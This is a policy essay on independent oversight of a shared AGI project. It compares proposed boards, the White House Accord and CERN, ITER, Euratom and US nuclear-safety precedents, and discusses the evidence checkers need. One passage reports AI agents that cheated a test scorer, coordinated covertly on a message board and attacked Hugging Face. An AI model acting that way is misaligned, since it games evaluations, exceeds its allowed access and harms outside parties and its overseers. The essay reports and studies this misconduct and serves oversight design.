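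The Mission Alignment Board would also draft a plan for stricter oversight as AI became more powerful. The plan would list the events that should trigger new checks, so that nobody had to invent them in a crisis. The blueprint is inconsistent about who would approve the plan. One passage requires the consent of both the governments and the institution's executive director, while another gives final approval to the governments. If the director's consent were necessary, the director could block closer supervision of his or her own work.

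### Could an agency find against its own members?

An outside body would not depend on the project's managers. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. The agency would inspect companies and data centres itself. Under a rival proposal, an international body would certify each country's regulators, and those regulators would carry out the inspections.

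Belfield expects the agency to grow slowly out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes. At first it might only compare what companies had promised with what they published. Later it could monitor chips remotely, and eventually send inspectors. Even then, inspectors might be limited to checking whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment on randomly chosen chips, because companies would want to protect their trade secrets. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its members did not agree on a model for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s. A project might train AGI well before an AI agency had reached that stage. An inspector who examined only chips would also not learn that a model had scored 58 percent.

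Member governments sometimes rule against one another. In September 2005 the IAEA's 35-country board found, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. But the countries that voted against Iran did not own its enrichment plants. Belfield thinks an AI agency would more likely consist of US allies, without China, and many of those allies would also own the project.

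The network of safety institutes from which he would build the agency has eleven members. Seven of them (Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States) are also founders of Intelsat for AGI. The other four are the European Union, France, Italy and Singapore. If each member had one vote, a simple majority would be six, so a ruling against the project would need the support of at least two of its owners even if all four non-owners voted for it. A two-thirds majority would need at least four owners.

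Owners might sometimes provide those votes. If a contractor lab had hidden a test result, it would have deceived all of them. If the US had told the lab to continue after its partners had voted for a halt, the partners might welcome an outside ruling. The owners' votes would be harder to get when they had jointly chosen to accept a risk, because they would have to condemn their own decision. The people most in need of a ruling might then live in countries with no vote in either body.

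Inviting countries such as India and Brazil to join would help, because they would share the danger without owning the project. They might, however, hesitate to offend governments that controlled their access to advanced AI. Belfield doubts that China would join, because of its rivalry with the US, its objections to chip export controls and American fears of espionage. The agency could also let its inspectors publish their findings before governments voted on them. Governments could still refuse to act, but they would find it harder to deny the facts.

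Under Belfield's proposal, the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment would enforce the agency's rulings by stopping chip exports to any state that failed its inspections. This threat would be much weaker against the US than against a small importer, because American companies design most of these chips.

### The White House Accord

The newest American arrangement makes companies mainly responsible for checking themselves. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and the president of OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement is voluntary. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*.

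The companies promised four layers of checks. They would monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team confirm that this monitoring worked, and bring in an independent outside auditor. A committee of independent directors would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. The Accord names no common auditor or standard method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the companies will meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that these steps will one day become law.

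In the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended". For example, if a company set its own limit on AI research skills at 70 percent and continued training a model that scored 58 percent, an auditor could confirm that the company had kept to its limit. The auditor would not have to ask whether 70 percent is a safe limit.

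Each company would presumably choose and pay its own auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and these auditors commonly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. It still gives good reason to doubt auditors hired by the companies they check, and a shared project could easily copy the central fund.

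In early November the accounting firm EY published Smith, Link and colleagues' *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (2026), which recommends more active oversight by directors. Accounting firms have long experience of checking whether a company's controls work, which is what auditors check under the Accord. Far fewer people can judge whether those controls would catch a dangerous ability in a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people with expertise in both AI and auditing are rare.

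### Insiders, outsiders and the scientists' letter

Two weeks after the Accord, on 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries argued in a published letter that voluntary commitments were not enough. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. They asked for an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks, and to keep a register of serious security incidents and eventually make it public. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they also wanted frontier models to run at first on computers with no connection to outside networks, under independent oversight.

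Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the call for international oversight. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". If carelessness caused the failures, the case for outside inspection is stronger, because an inspector can check whether a model's computers have an internet connection without understanding the model's abilities.

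Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. That may be true of models that companies sell in Europe, but the Act would have much less power over a model that a project in Texas used only for its own research and never released.

Containment, however, is easy for outsiders to check. Test scores are harder for them to judge, because most of the people who know the model well work for the developer. These employees can also spot a problem during training, when a halt would do the most good. The objection to using them as checkers is that their salaries and careers depend on the project. Supporters of internal checkers reply that the law can give such checkers fixed terms, a separate budget and a duty to report to someone other than their managers.

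Outside checkers are freer to give an unwelcome answer, but they depend on others for access. Until 11 October the Trump administration was blocking American labs from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing, CNA reported. Without that access, the institute could not test those models early, however independent or skilled it was. Supporters of outside checks reply that a project's founders can guarantee access in the treaty and in their contracts with the labs.

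They can also point to outsiders who already have the necessary skill. On 26 August METR and Redwood Research published an independent assessment of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. However, the investigators were examining a known incident and could hardly have traced so many agents without OpenAI's records. Outsiders might also lose their skill if the project had a monopoly on frontier AI, since they would have no frontier models to practise on unless the project gave them access.

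The founders could more easily guarantee outsiders access and training than free employees from any interest in the project's success. This is a reason to have outsiders make the binding judgement and insiders do most of the testing. But if the outsiders saw only what insiders chose to send them, they would be in the same position as the Australian officials who began with OpenAI's account of its own breach. As in Gujarat, a second team would need to repeat a random selection of the tests, with its own staff and new tasks.

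No existing plan combines all these features. Several do not specify payment or dismissal, so the entries marked "presumably" in this table are inferences from the rest of each plan.

| Checker | Who appoints? | Who pays? | Who can dismiss? | Do findings bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | The President, with the Senate's consent | Presumably Congress | Presumably the President, within limits set by law | Yes, under an Act of Congress |
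| The same board in a multi-government project | Member governments, by vote or one seat each | Presumably the members jointly | Whoever the treaty names | Only where the treaty and each host's law make them binding |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's audit and risk teams | Presumably project leaders, or the President for a special inspector general | Presumably the project or Congress | Presumably whoever appoints them | No, they inform the board and project leaders |
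| CFG's Mission Alignment Board | Governments at first; later its members propose successors for approval | Presumably the institution | Presumably the governments | No, but part of each audit is public |
| CFG's Scaling and Deployment Board | Governments | Presumably the institution | Presumably the governments | No, governments decide |
| Belfield's International AI Agency | Presumably member governments | Presumably member governments | Presumably member governments | Only if members act on them, for example by withholding chips |
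| Outside auditor under the White House Accord | Presumably the company under audit | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | No, though a committee of its directors should see that it fixes problems |

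## How was safety enforced in earlier joint and government-run projects?

Checkers in some older projects have had to tell the owners to stop, which no body proposed for checking an AGI project has yet had to do. Intelsat shows how governments divide votes, but its satellites endangered almost nobody. Better evidence on safety comes from the European system for tracking nuclear material, the American nuclear weapons plants, and two research projects owned jointly by many governments.

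### CERN

CERN, the particle physics laboratory that many AI proposals are named after, lies across the border between France and Switzerland. As an intergovernmental organisation, it can adopt its own safety rules, which prevail over national law, according to *SPS Beam Dump Facility* (2019), a design study for a new CERN installation. Where CERN has no rule on a subject, the law of the country where the building stands generally applies.

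A safety unit inside CERN monitors compliance. If a machine cannot meet normal standards, its builders need the unit's clearance, which requires a risk assessment and measures to compensate for the unmet standards. The unit reports directly to the Director-General, who is ultimately responsible for safety under CERN's safety policy. The Director-General also answers to the member governments for getting the accelerators running, and is therefore the person the unit's findings are most likely to inconvenience.

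Outside bodies also check radiation safety at CERN. France and Switzerland used to have separate agreements with CERN, so different rules could apply in two parts of the same tunnel. In November 2010 the three parties signed a joint agreement. *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (ASN, 2010) describes it as the first common legal basis for the two countries' control of CERN. ASN was France's nuclear safety authority at the time.

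CERN writes its own radiation rules, but the French and Swiss authorities certify that these protect people as well as national law would. The draft that CERN (2010) submitted to its governing council also requires CERN to report any significant event immediately. Inspectors agree the dates and themes of their visits with CERN beforehand, and can arrange extra visits if needed.

It is less clear what CERN must do if the inspectors find something wrong. In the English draft, CERN must "respond" to their observations and requests, which it could do by explaining why it disagreed. The German translation in the Swiss Federal Council's *Abkommen zwischen dem Schweizerischen Bundesrat, der Regierung der Französischen Republik* (2011) uses a verb that normally means "comply with". The parties signed only the French text, so neither wording is decisive. A founding agreement for an AGI project could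 contain the same ambiguity, and a lab would have good reason to prefer the weaker verb.

The agreement preserves each host country's right to protect its own security, which may include asking CERN to suspend operations. Disputes about the agreement's meaning go first to the president of CERN's council, then possibly to the full council, and finally to a single arbitrator. The agreement does not require a machine to stop while a dispute is being settled.

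The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's largest accelerator, went through an earlier version of this process. *Licensing procedure for LHC* (Roy, 2007) describes a French review that lasted more than two years. CERN supplied an 832-page safety report and 135 pages of operating rules, and the two sides exchanged about 300 pages of faxes. IRSN finished without making any formal recommendations. Roy, who worked in a CERN safety unit, called this a first. The machine may have been unusually well designed, or the reviewers may have settled their objections informally during the review. Roy regarded CERN and France as equal partners, and warned that an intergovernmental organisation should never agree to abide by a national licensing scheme.

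People outside these institutions had little success in challenging the LHC. Some critics feared its collisions would create a tiny black hole that could grow and destroy the Earth. An American court dismissed their lawsuit because it had no jurisdiction over the collider, as Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* reported. CERN is also immune from its member states' courts in its official work. A German citizen living in Zurich therefore sued Germany, asking it to use its influence as a member to limit collisions to energies older machines had already reached.

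Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), refused to take up the complaint. It held that assessing a disputed scientific risk is the government's job, and that courts can only check whether the government has done it properly. The complainant had shown that no experiment had disproved the danger, but had given no coherent reason to think it existed. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a lawyer's study of the controversy, found the physicists' assurances "quite lacking" and argued that courts should be willing to decide such cases, though it did not call for the collider to close.

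An electrical fault stopped the LHC on 19 September 2008, nine days after the first beam. A faulty connection released tonnes of helium into the tunnel and damaged dozens of magnets. Repairs took fourteen months, and CERN then chose to run the machine at about half its design energy. No outside body had to order the shutdown or the lower energy, because the collider was broken and running it at full energy might have broken it again. A lab whose model is too capable doesn't have this reason to stop, because its model still works.

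### ITER and the French regulator

ITER's founders accepted the kind of national licensing that Roy wanted CERN to avoid. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France. Its seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Under Article 14 of their 2006 agreement, the organisation must observe French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing, even though it has many of the usual immunities of an international body. The commissioners of ASN, France's nuclear safety regulator, served single six-year terms, and the government could not dismiss any of the five for an unwelcome decision.

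ASN controlled construction through hold points, stages that the builder may not begin without the regulator's consent. It set one in November 2013 for assembling the reactor inside its outer casing. ITER therefore needed ASN's consent to weld together the first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel ring in which fusion will take place. World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator* explains that this step was considered irreversible.

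ITER asked for permission on 1 February 2021 and hoped to have it a year later. ASN refused on 25 January 2022 in a letter to ITER's director-general (ASN, 2022). Several of its objections concerned radiation. ITER expected the reactor to produce more neutrons over its life than the maximum the design was supposed to allow for. ITER's radiation maps did not properly account for materials that would gradually become radioactive, so they did not show that workers would be safe. ITER had also not finished designing the shielding.

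Shielding is heavy, so these gaps also cast doubt on whether the building could carry the load. ITER's calculations for the concrete structure left out recent changes in the machine's weight and the most severe earthquake that ASN wanted ITER to consider. They also left out an existing defect in the base slab, which had come away from some of its earthquake supports. The first two sections of the vessel had the wrong dimensions, so ITER could not guarantee that its methods for welding them and inspecting the welds would work. ASN told ITER to finish the design, recommended a thorough review with outside contributors, and asked it not to do anything to the faulty sections that would be hard to undo.

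Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn't clear* described this as an order to halt assembly. ASN did not need to order a halt, because the 2013 rule already prohibited this stage until ASN agreed. The sections could not be joined if ASN took another year to decide or never replied. ITER's *Tokamak assembly hold point* presented the exchange as a normal part of licensing a machine that was the first of its kind for both sides.

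ITER carried on with work that it could reverse. It had one module of the vessel in the assembly pit and meant to correct the dimensions of the vessel section there. Its plans changed because of a second problem, defective cooling pipes on the thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the superconducting magnets. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, concluded that there was now no alternative to lifting the module out, according to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*. Nuclear News' *ITER leaders outline plan for component repairs and replacements* (2023) reported that in January 2023 ITER was undoing part of its assembly work. The prohibition was still in force, and ASN asked ITER for a completely new file in its report on 2022.

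ASN's letter did not mention the cooling pipes. Nuclear News reported in January 2023 that ITER had first detected problems more than a year earlier and had made them public less than two months earlier. So a hold point that ASN had set for other reasons also kept ITER from welding together parts that it would have to take apart. This is a strong argument for requiring consent before an irreversible step, because the requirement can help even when the checker has not found every fault.

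In 2024 ITER announced that research would start in 2034. Its earlier schedule called for first plasma in 2025. Manufacturing defects and the pandemic account for much of the difference, so it can't all be attributed to the French nuclear regulator, ASN. But the members paid for years of extra work, and there is no sign that any of them persuaded France to let ITER proceed without ASN's consent.

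### Euratom and the missing uranium

The 1957 treaty that created the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) makes the European Commission responsible for checking that companies in member states do not divert nuclear material from its declared use. The treaty calls these checks safeguards. Inspectors count and weigh uranium but leave reactor safety mostly to national authorities. In an AGI project, the nearest equivalent would be a checker who tracked every copy of the model weights.

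Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission and have a right of access at all times to the places, records and people they need. A government may send someone to accompany them if this does not delay them. If a company refuses entry, the Commission can ask the president of the European Court of Justice for an order, which must come within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself. Euratom formally owns the most sensitive nuclear materials, but the companies have the right to use them.

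Article 83 of the treaty lets the Commission sanction a company by warning it, withdrawing financial or technical help, putting it under outside administrators for up to four months, or taking away its nuclear material. The Commission and the national government must agree on who the administrators are.

The European Commission used the third of these in 1990 against Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF), which made reactor fuel at Lingen in Germany. On 8 May, workers moved a pallet to remove a box of uranium pellets. According to the Commission, someone then mistakenly put the pallet outside, near the store for empty containers, and forgot it. It still held three boxes, one of them containing almost 50 kilograms of uranium oxide. The containers evidently then went abroad, since the Commission found that ANF had failed to give advance notice of an export. ANF had also broken the rules on recording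 changes in its stock.

The Commission wrote to the company, held a hearing in Brussels on 13 July and announced its decision on 1 August, less than three months after the mistake. It placed ANF under administration for four months, but only for safeguards matters, so the company's managers could still run the rest of the business. An equivalent measure at a lab would put an outsider in charge of access to the weights while the chief executive continued to run everything else.

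ANF appealed. Under the Euratom treaty, an appeal suspends a sanction unless the Court orders immediate enforcement, so the Commission had to ask for such an order. The European Court of Justice's *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1990), dated 7 December, concerns this request. By then, more than four months had passed since the Commission's decision, and the administration was supposed to last only four. The European Court of Justice (1993) gave its final judgment on 21 January 1993. That judgment could clarify the law for later cases, but it came two and a half years after the sanction, which is longer than any training run lasts.

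Suspending sanctions during an appeal protects companies from mistakes by the Commission, and ANF's error did not need urgent action. In an AGI project, the same rule would let a lab keep control of the weights until its appeal was decided. The founders could instead make sanctions take effect immediately and let the lab claim compensation if it won. They would also need to consider Euratom's exemption for material in military use, because a similar exemption might let a government keep inspectors away from a model just by declaring that it was for defence.

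### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The plants that make American nuclear weapons grew out of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy owns them and hires contractors to run them, much as a shared AGI project might hire a lab. For decades the department and its predecessors also decided whether the plants were safe. In 1987 a committee of the US National Research Council examined the reactors that made material for weapons. It found that the department had relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems and recommend fixes.

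Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board the following year. The President appoints up to five experts in nuclear safety with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Board reviews the department's safety standards, investigates problems at the plants and examines the designs of new ones. It can hold hearings and require witnesses to testify. However, the department writes the rules, and the Board cannot close a plant, fine a contractor or refuse a licence.

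The Board's main tool is the formal recommendation. The Secretary of Energy has 45 days to publicly accept or reject one, in whole or in part. If the Secretary rejects it and the Board repeats it, the Secretary must make a final decision, publish the reasons and report to Congress. If the Board believes there is an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, it sends its recommendation to the President, who decides. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for an AGI project would have much more power, because work could not proceed without its approval.

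The law also covers conflicts between safety and weapons production. If a recommendation would cost too much, or would affect the department's ability to supply the weapons that the President has approved, the Secretary must report this to the President and Congress. The department can therefore put production first, but it has to disclose that it is doing so, and much of the Board's influence depends on how embarrassing that disclosure would be.

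The department has usually accepted the Board's recommendations but has not always carried them out on time. When production of plutonium parts stopped at the end of the Cold War, large amounts of plutonium and other dangerous material were left in forms that were unsafe to store for long. In May 1994 the Board recommended that the department stabilise the most dangerous material within two to three years and the rest within eight. The department agreed but fell behind, and in January 2000 the Board issued a new recommendation on the same subject.

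The Board could not order a contractor to stop work, but the contractor's own leader could. In June 2013 the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory stopped most work in its plutonium building because of weaknesses in the precautions against an accidental nuclear chain reaction. The Board's staff had raised concerns about these weaknesses. Full operations did not resume for more than three years. This is evidence that lab leaders will sometimes halt their own work, though the director did not face a rival laboratory that would sell the same product if Los Alamos paused.

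The Board's hardest dispute was over access. The 1988 law gave the Board "ready access" to whatever facilities, staff and information it considered necessary. On 14 May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which set new terms for dealing with the Board. The order defined the public as people outside a site's boundary, which left out the workers inside. It let officials withhold drafts and internal deliberations. It also excluded facilities that the department had placed in lower hazard categories, so the department could keep the Board out of a building by putting it in one of those categories.

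The department argued that the order updated an old manual, clarified responsibilities and left the law unchanged. Officials often want to discuss a problem privately before they commit themselves, and they may speak less freely in front of a critic. The Board replied that the order contradicted the law. It held public hearings on the order but could not cancel it. It also had little leverage over the department, because it could only publish another recommendation, which the department could accept or reject.

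Congress settled the matter in December 2019, nineteen months after the order. The new law gave the Board "prompt and unfettered access" regardless of a facility's hazard category, and stated that the Board's work covered the safety of employees and contractors. The department could refuse access only to a person who lacked clearance or did not need the information. It replaced its order in June 2020 and signed a memorandum with the Board on working together in February 2022. The Board won because members of Congress were willing to take its side. In a multi-government project, the partners would have to agree in advance on who would fill Congress's role.

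### Which checkers had real power

| Project | Who wrote the safety rules? | Who inspected? | Who could stop work? | What happened in a dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | CERN, with French and Swiss certification for radiation | CERN's safety unit, and the two host authorities for radiation | CERN's own leaders; the hosts could request a suspension | Courts refused to restrict the LHC |
| ITER | France | ASN, with IRSN's advice | ASN, by withholding consent | Welding of the vessel did not begin |
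| Euratom | The Community, for nuclear material | The Commission's inspectors | The Commission could impose administrators or withdraw material | ANF appealed, and the Commission had to ask the Court for immediate enforcement |
| US weapons plants | The Department of Energy | The department and the Safety Board | The department and its contractors | Congress restored the Board's access after nineteen months |

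ASN's authority over ITER came from French law, not from a vote among the members, and the members had accepted that law before construction began. By the time they strongly wanted the vessel welded, they would have had to change the founding agreement or French law to avoid the regulator. Partners in an AGI project will also find it easiest to agree to a strict checker early, before anyone knows whose model it will delay.

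The arrangement works only if the host has a competent and independent regulator. France already had dozens of power reactors and a regulator that was used to saying no to their owners. The United States has no comparable regulator for AI. If a shared project promised only to obey American law, its partners would be trusting whatever agency Congress later created, whose leaders the President might be able to dismiss. The partners would do better to write the hold points into the treaty and name a regulator whose members no single government could remove.

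The regulator also needs some independence from the project's success. France wanted ITER and had won a hard competition with Japan to host it, but ASN's commissioners would not lose their jobs if the project ran late. The Department of Energy was in a weaker position to judge its plants because it also had to deliver the weapons. Congress improved the advice the department received but left the final decision with the department.

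Even without legal power, the Safety Board probably prompted repairs that the department would otherwise have postponed, by criticizing it publicly. But the Board's influence depends on public attention and sympathetic legislators. An AGI project's most important findings would probably be secret, so a partner government might never learn that its own checker had been overruled.

### How far the comparison holds for AGI

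Nuclear inspectors can measure most of what they care about. They can weigh uranium and record radiation doses in agreed units, and two competent laboratories that test the same sample should get nearly the same result. ANF could dispute its punishment, but it could hardly deny that the box contained 50 kilograms of uranium oxide. The lab in the earlier example, however, can argue at length about whether a score of 58 percent means anything.

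ITER is a closer parallel than it first appears. No such reactor had ever been built or run, so ASN had to judge calculations about a future machine instead of comparing radiation readings with a limit. ASN did not have to prove that the reactor would be dangerous, because ITER had to show that it would be safe. That approach could work for AI even while the science is immature. For example, a regulator could refuse a training run because the lab's safety case left out the latest changes to its training method, without knowing how the model would turn out. However, ASN and ITER agreed on the physics behind the calculations. AI researchers have no equally reliable theory for predicting a model's abilities or motives, so a cautious regulator might never approve anything, while a lenient one could approve almost anything.

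AI development also moves much faster than these reviews did. ASN took 358 days to answer ITER's request, and the review of the LHC lasted more than two years. An AI company could train several models in that time. Reviewers could avoid some of the delay by starting before the training run. The French experts reviewed the collider while CERN was building it, and an AI project could have its plans reviewed while it builds a data centre. A pause may also cost less in AI, because engineers can save a checkpoint and resume from it later, although the idle chips would still be expensive.

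Irreversible steps are easier to see in construction than in AI development. Each section of ITER's vessel weighs 440 tons, and welding two together takes specialised machines and many witnesses, whereas a model can become harder to control when somebody copies a file. A hold point before the start of a large training run would be fairly visible, because the run occupies a huge cluster for weeks. One before internal deployment would be much easier to evade, because an engineer might need only a few minutes to give colleagues access to a checkpoint.

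Rivalry is probably the biggest difference. ITER's members share the results, and none of them expected a ten-year delay in fusion to make them lose a war. American weapons production faced the strongest military pressure of the four cases, and Congress chose a board that could only make recommendations. Four cases can't show that rivalry was the reason, since secrecy and the department's long history of regulating itself may have mattered as much. But governments that expect AGI to decide the balance of power would have at least as strong a motive to keep the final decision for themselves.

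The LHC litigation could matter more for AGI than for physics. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected the black hole complaint because the complainant had not backed it with a coherent argument. But the court also said that when experts seriously discuss a risk of catastrophic or apocalyptic damage, or cannot completely exclude it, the state must take suitable precautions and must not take part in the activity itself. Germany would be a founder of the Intelsat for AGI plan, and many leading AI researchers take the danger of catastrophe seriously, so a German citizen could bring a stronger case against Germany's participation than the complainant had against the LHC. The government would reply that its safeguards were adequate, and the court might well defer to it again. Even if the citizen won, the ruling would bind only Germany, and the other eight founders could continue without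 it.

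## What must a checker be able to see?

ASN found the gaps in ITER's plans because French law required ITER to hand over its calculations. A checker at an AGI project would need a right to similar records, and to information a lab might prefer to keep from outsiders, such as its training methods and its engineers' private opinions of a model.

### Six kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
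|---|---|---|
| Computing records | How large each training run was, and whether the lab carried out any it had not declared | What the model can do |
| Training data and methods | Whether test tasks leaked into the data, and what behaviour the training rewarded | Whether the model learned that behaviour |
| Model weights | How the model performs in tests that the checker chooses | What staff have already used the model for |
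| Test results | How the model scored in the lab's own tests | What other tests would have found |
| Logs of internal use | Who used the model, for what, and what it did | Anything that nobody logged |
| Private interviews with staff | What worries the people who know the model best, and which records to ask for | Whether those people are right |

A checker can verify the size of a training run with simple arithmetic. Suppose a lab declares a run of 10²⁶ operations, but the cluster's logs show 100,000 chips each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for six weeks. That makes about 1.45 × 10²⁶, so the lab has to explain almost a third of the work. It may have repeated a stage that failed, or it may have trained a second model. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips at first, so they can tell training from the use of finished models. But better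 algorithms can make a model more capable without extra chips. The same proposal relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect forbidden research on such algorithms.

Checkers often see only the test results that a lab chooses to supply. Suppose the council in the earlier example receives a one-page report giving the model's score as 47 percent, below the limit of 50. The report could be accurate and still mislead the council, which would not know to ask about what was left out. Computing records would show that training had continued for two weeks after the test. A checker with the latest weights could repeat the test and get 58. Logs would show that researchers were already using the model to design experiments, and the training data would help to establish whether the model had trained on any of the test tasks. An engineer might mention in an interview that the testers had given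 the model one hour per task, when it usually works for eight.

Outside testers of real models have often worked with little more than the council has. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that these testers often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define what is appropriate. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although the risks depend on how developers use the models internally. A tester with only that access could not enforce a rule on internal deployment.

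Logs are much less useful if the lab selects which ones the checker reads. If one agent run in 10,000 involves serious misconduct, a random sample of 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of including a case. The checker would need to read about 30,000 randomly chosen runs for a 95% chance. If the lab picked the sample, it could leave out every such case without altering any logs.

### The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face

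*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) shows what three outsiders could learn inside a lab in six days. It describes what they found about the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and the terms they worked under. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They took no payment from OpenAI. On 29 July they agreed with the company on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added.

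OpenAI gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers and used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse the data. However, they could not question the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use that model either. The investigators also had to ask for each set of data because they could not search the company's systems themselves.

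They found that the agents had been taking a hacking test that included many impossible tasks. The agents looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer and shared their work in over 70,000 messages and files. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the others.

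OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice, which changed the report considerably. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. They then took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They estimated from this that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Checkers in a shared project could compare any two sets of records in the same way, since one will often reveal what is missing from the other.

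The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion had spread, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. It also left out three questions that METR had earlier said such an inquiry could address: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators could therefore establish a great deal about what the agents had done, but little about whether it was safe to resume training, which the owners of a project would most need to know. The Decoder reported that METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

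There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A partner government's inspectors would want to use another developer's model for this work, but if the project had a monopoly on frontier AI, they might not find one good enough.

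### From employee-like access to four pilots

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators longer access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said embedded evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised these evaluators "employee-like access".

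In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations asked for embedded evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, for direct one-on-one conversations with staff, and for protection from retaliation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that the assessments run continuously, so that evaluators can check whether a company has fixed a problem.

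Anthropic chose Faculty, a specialist AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. The Forum's letter says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work. When it announced the choice, Anthropic had not decided what Faculty could see or how Faculty would report.

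The companies then negotiated over publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

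On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The company linked the plan to its promises under the White House Accord. OpenAI would give the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

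Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, so readers can compare them with what the Forum's letter asked for.

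| What the Forum's letter asked for | What Transluce and OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| Access equal to that of highly privileged staff | A handful of models, selected tests, safety case documents and many transcripts; OpenAI decides whether to grant more |
| Editorial control and publication of findings | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and the report cannot include results on internal-only models |
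| Unfiltered contact with the board | Transluce can take concerns to the board's safety committee, which receives the full findings |
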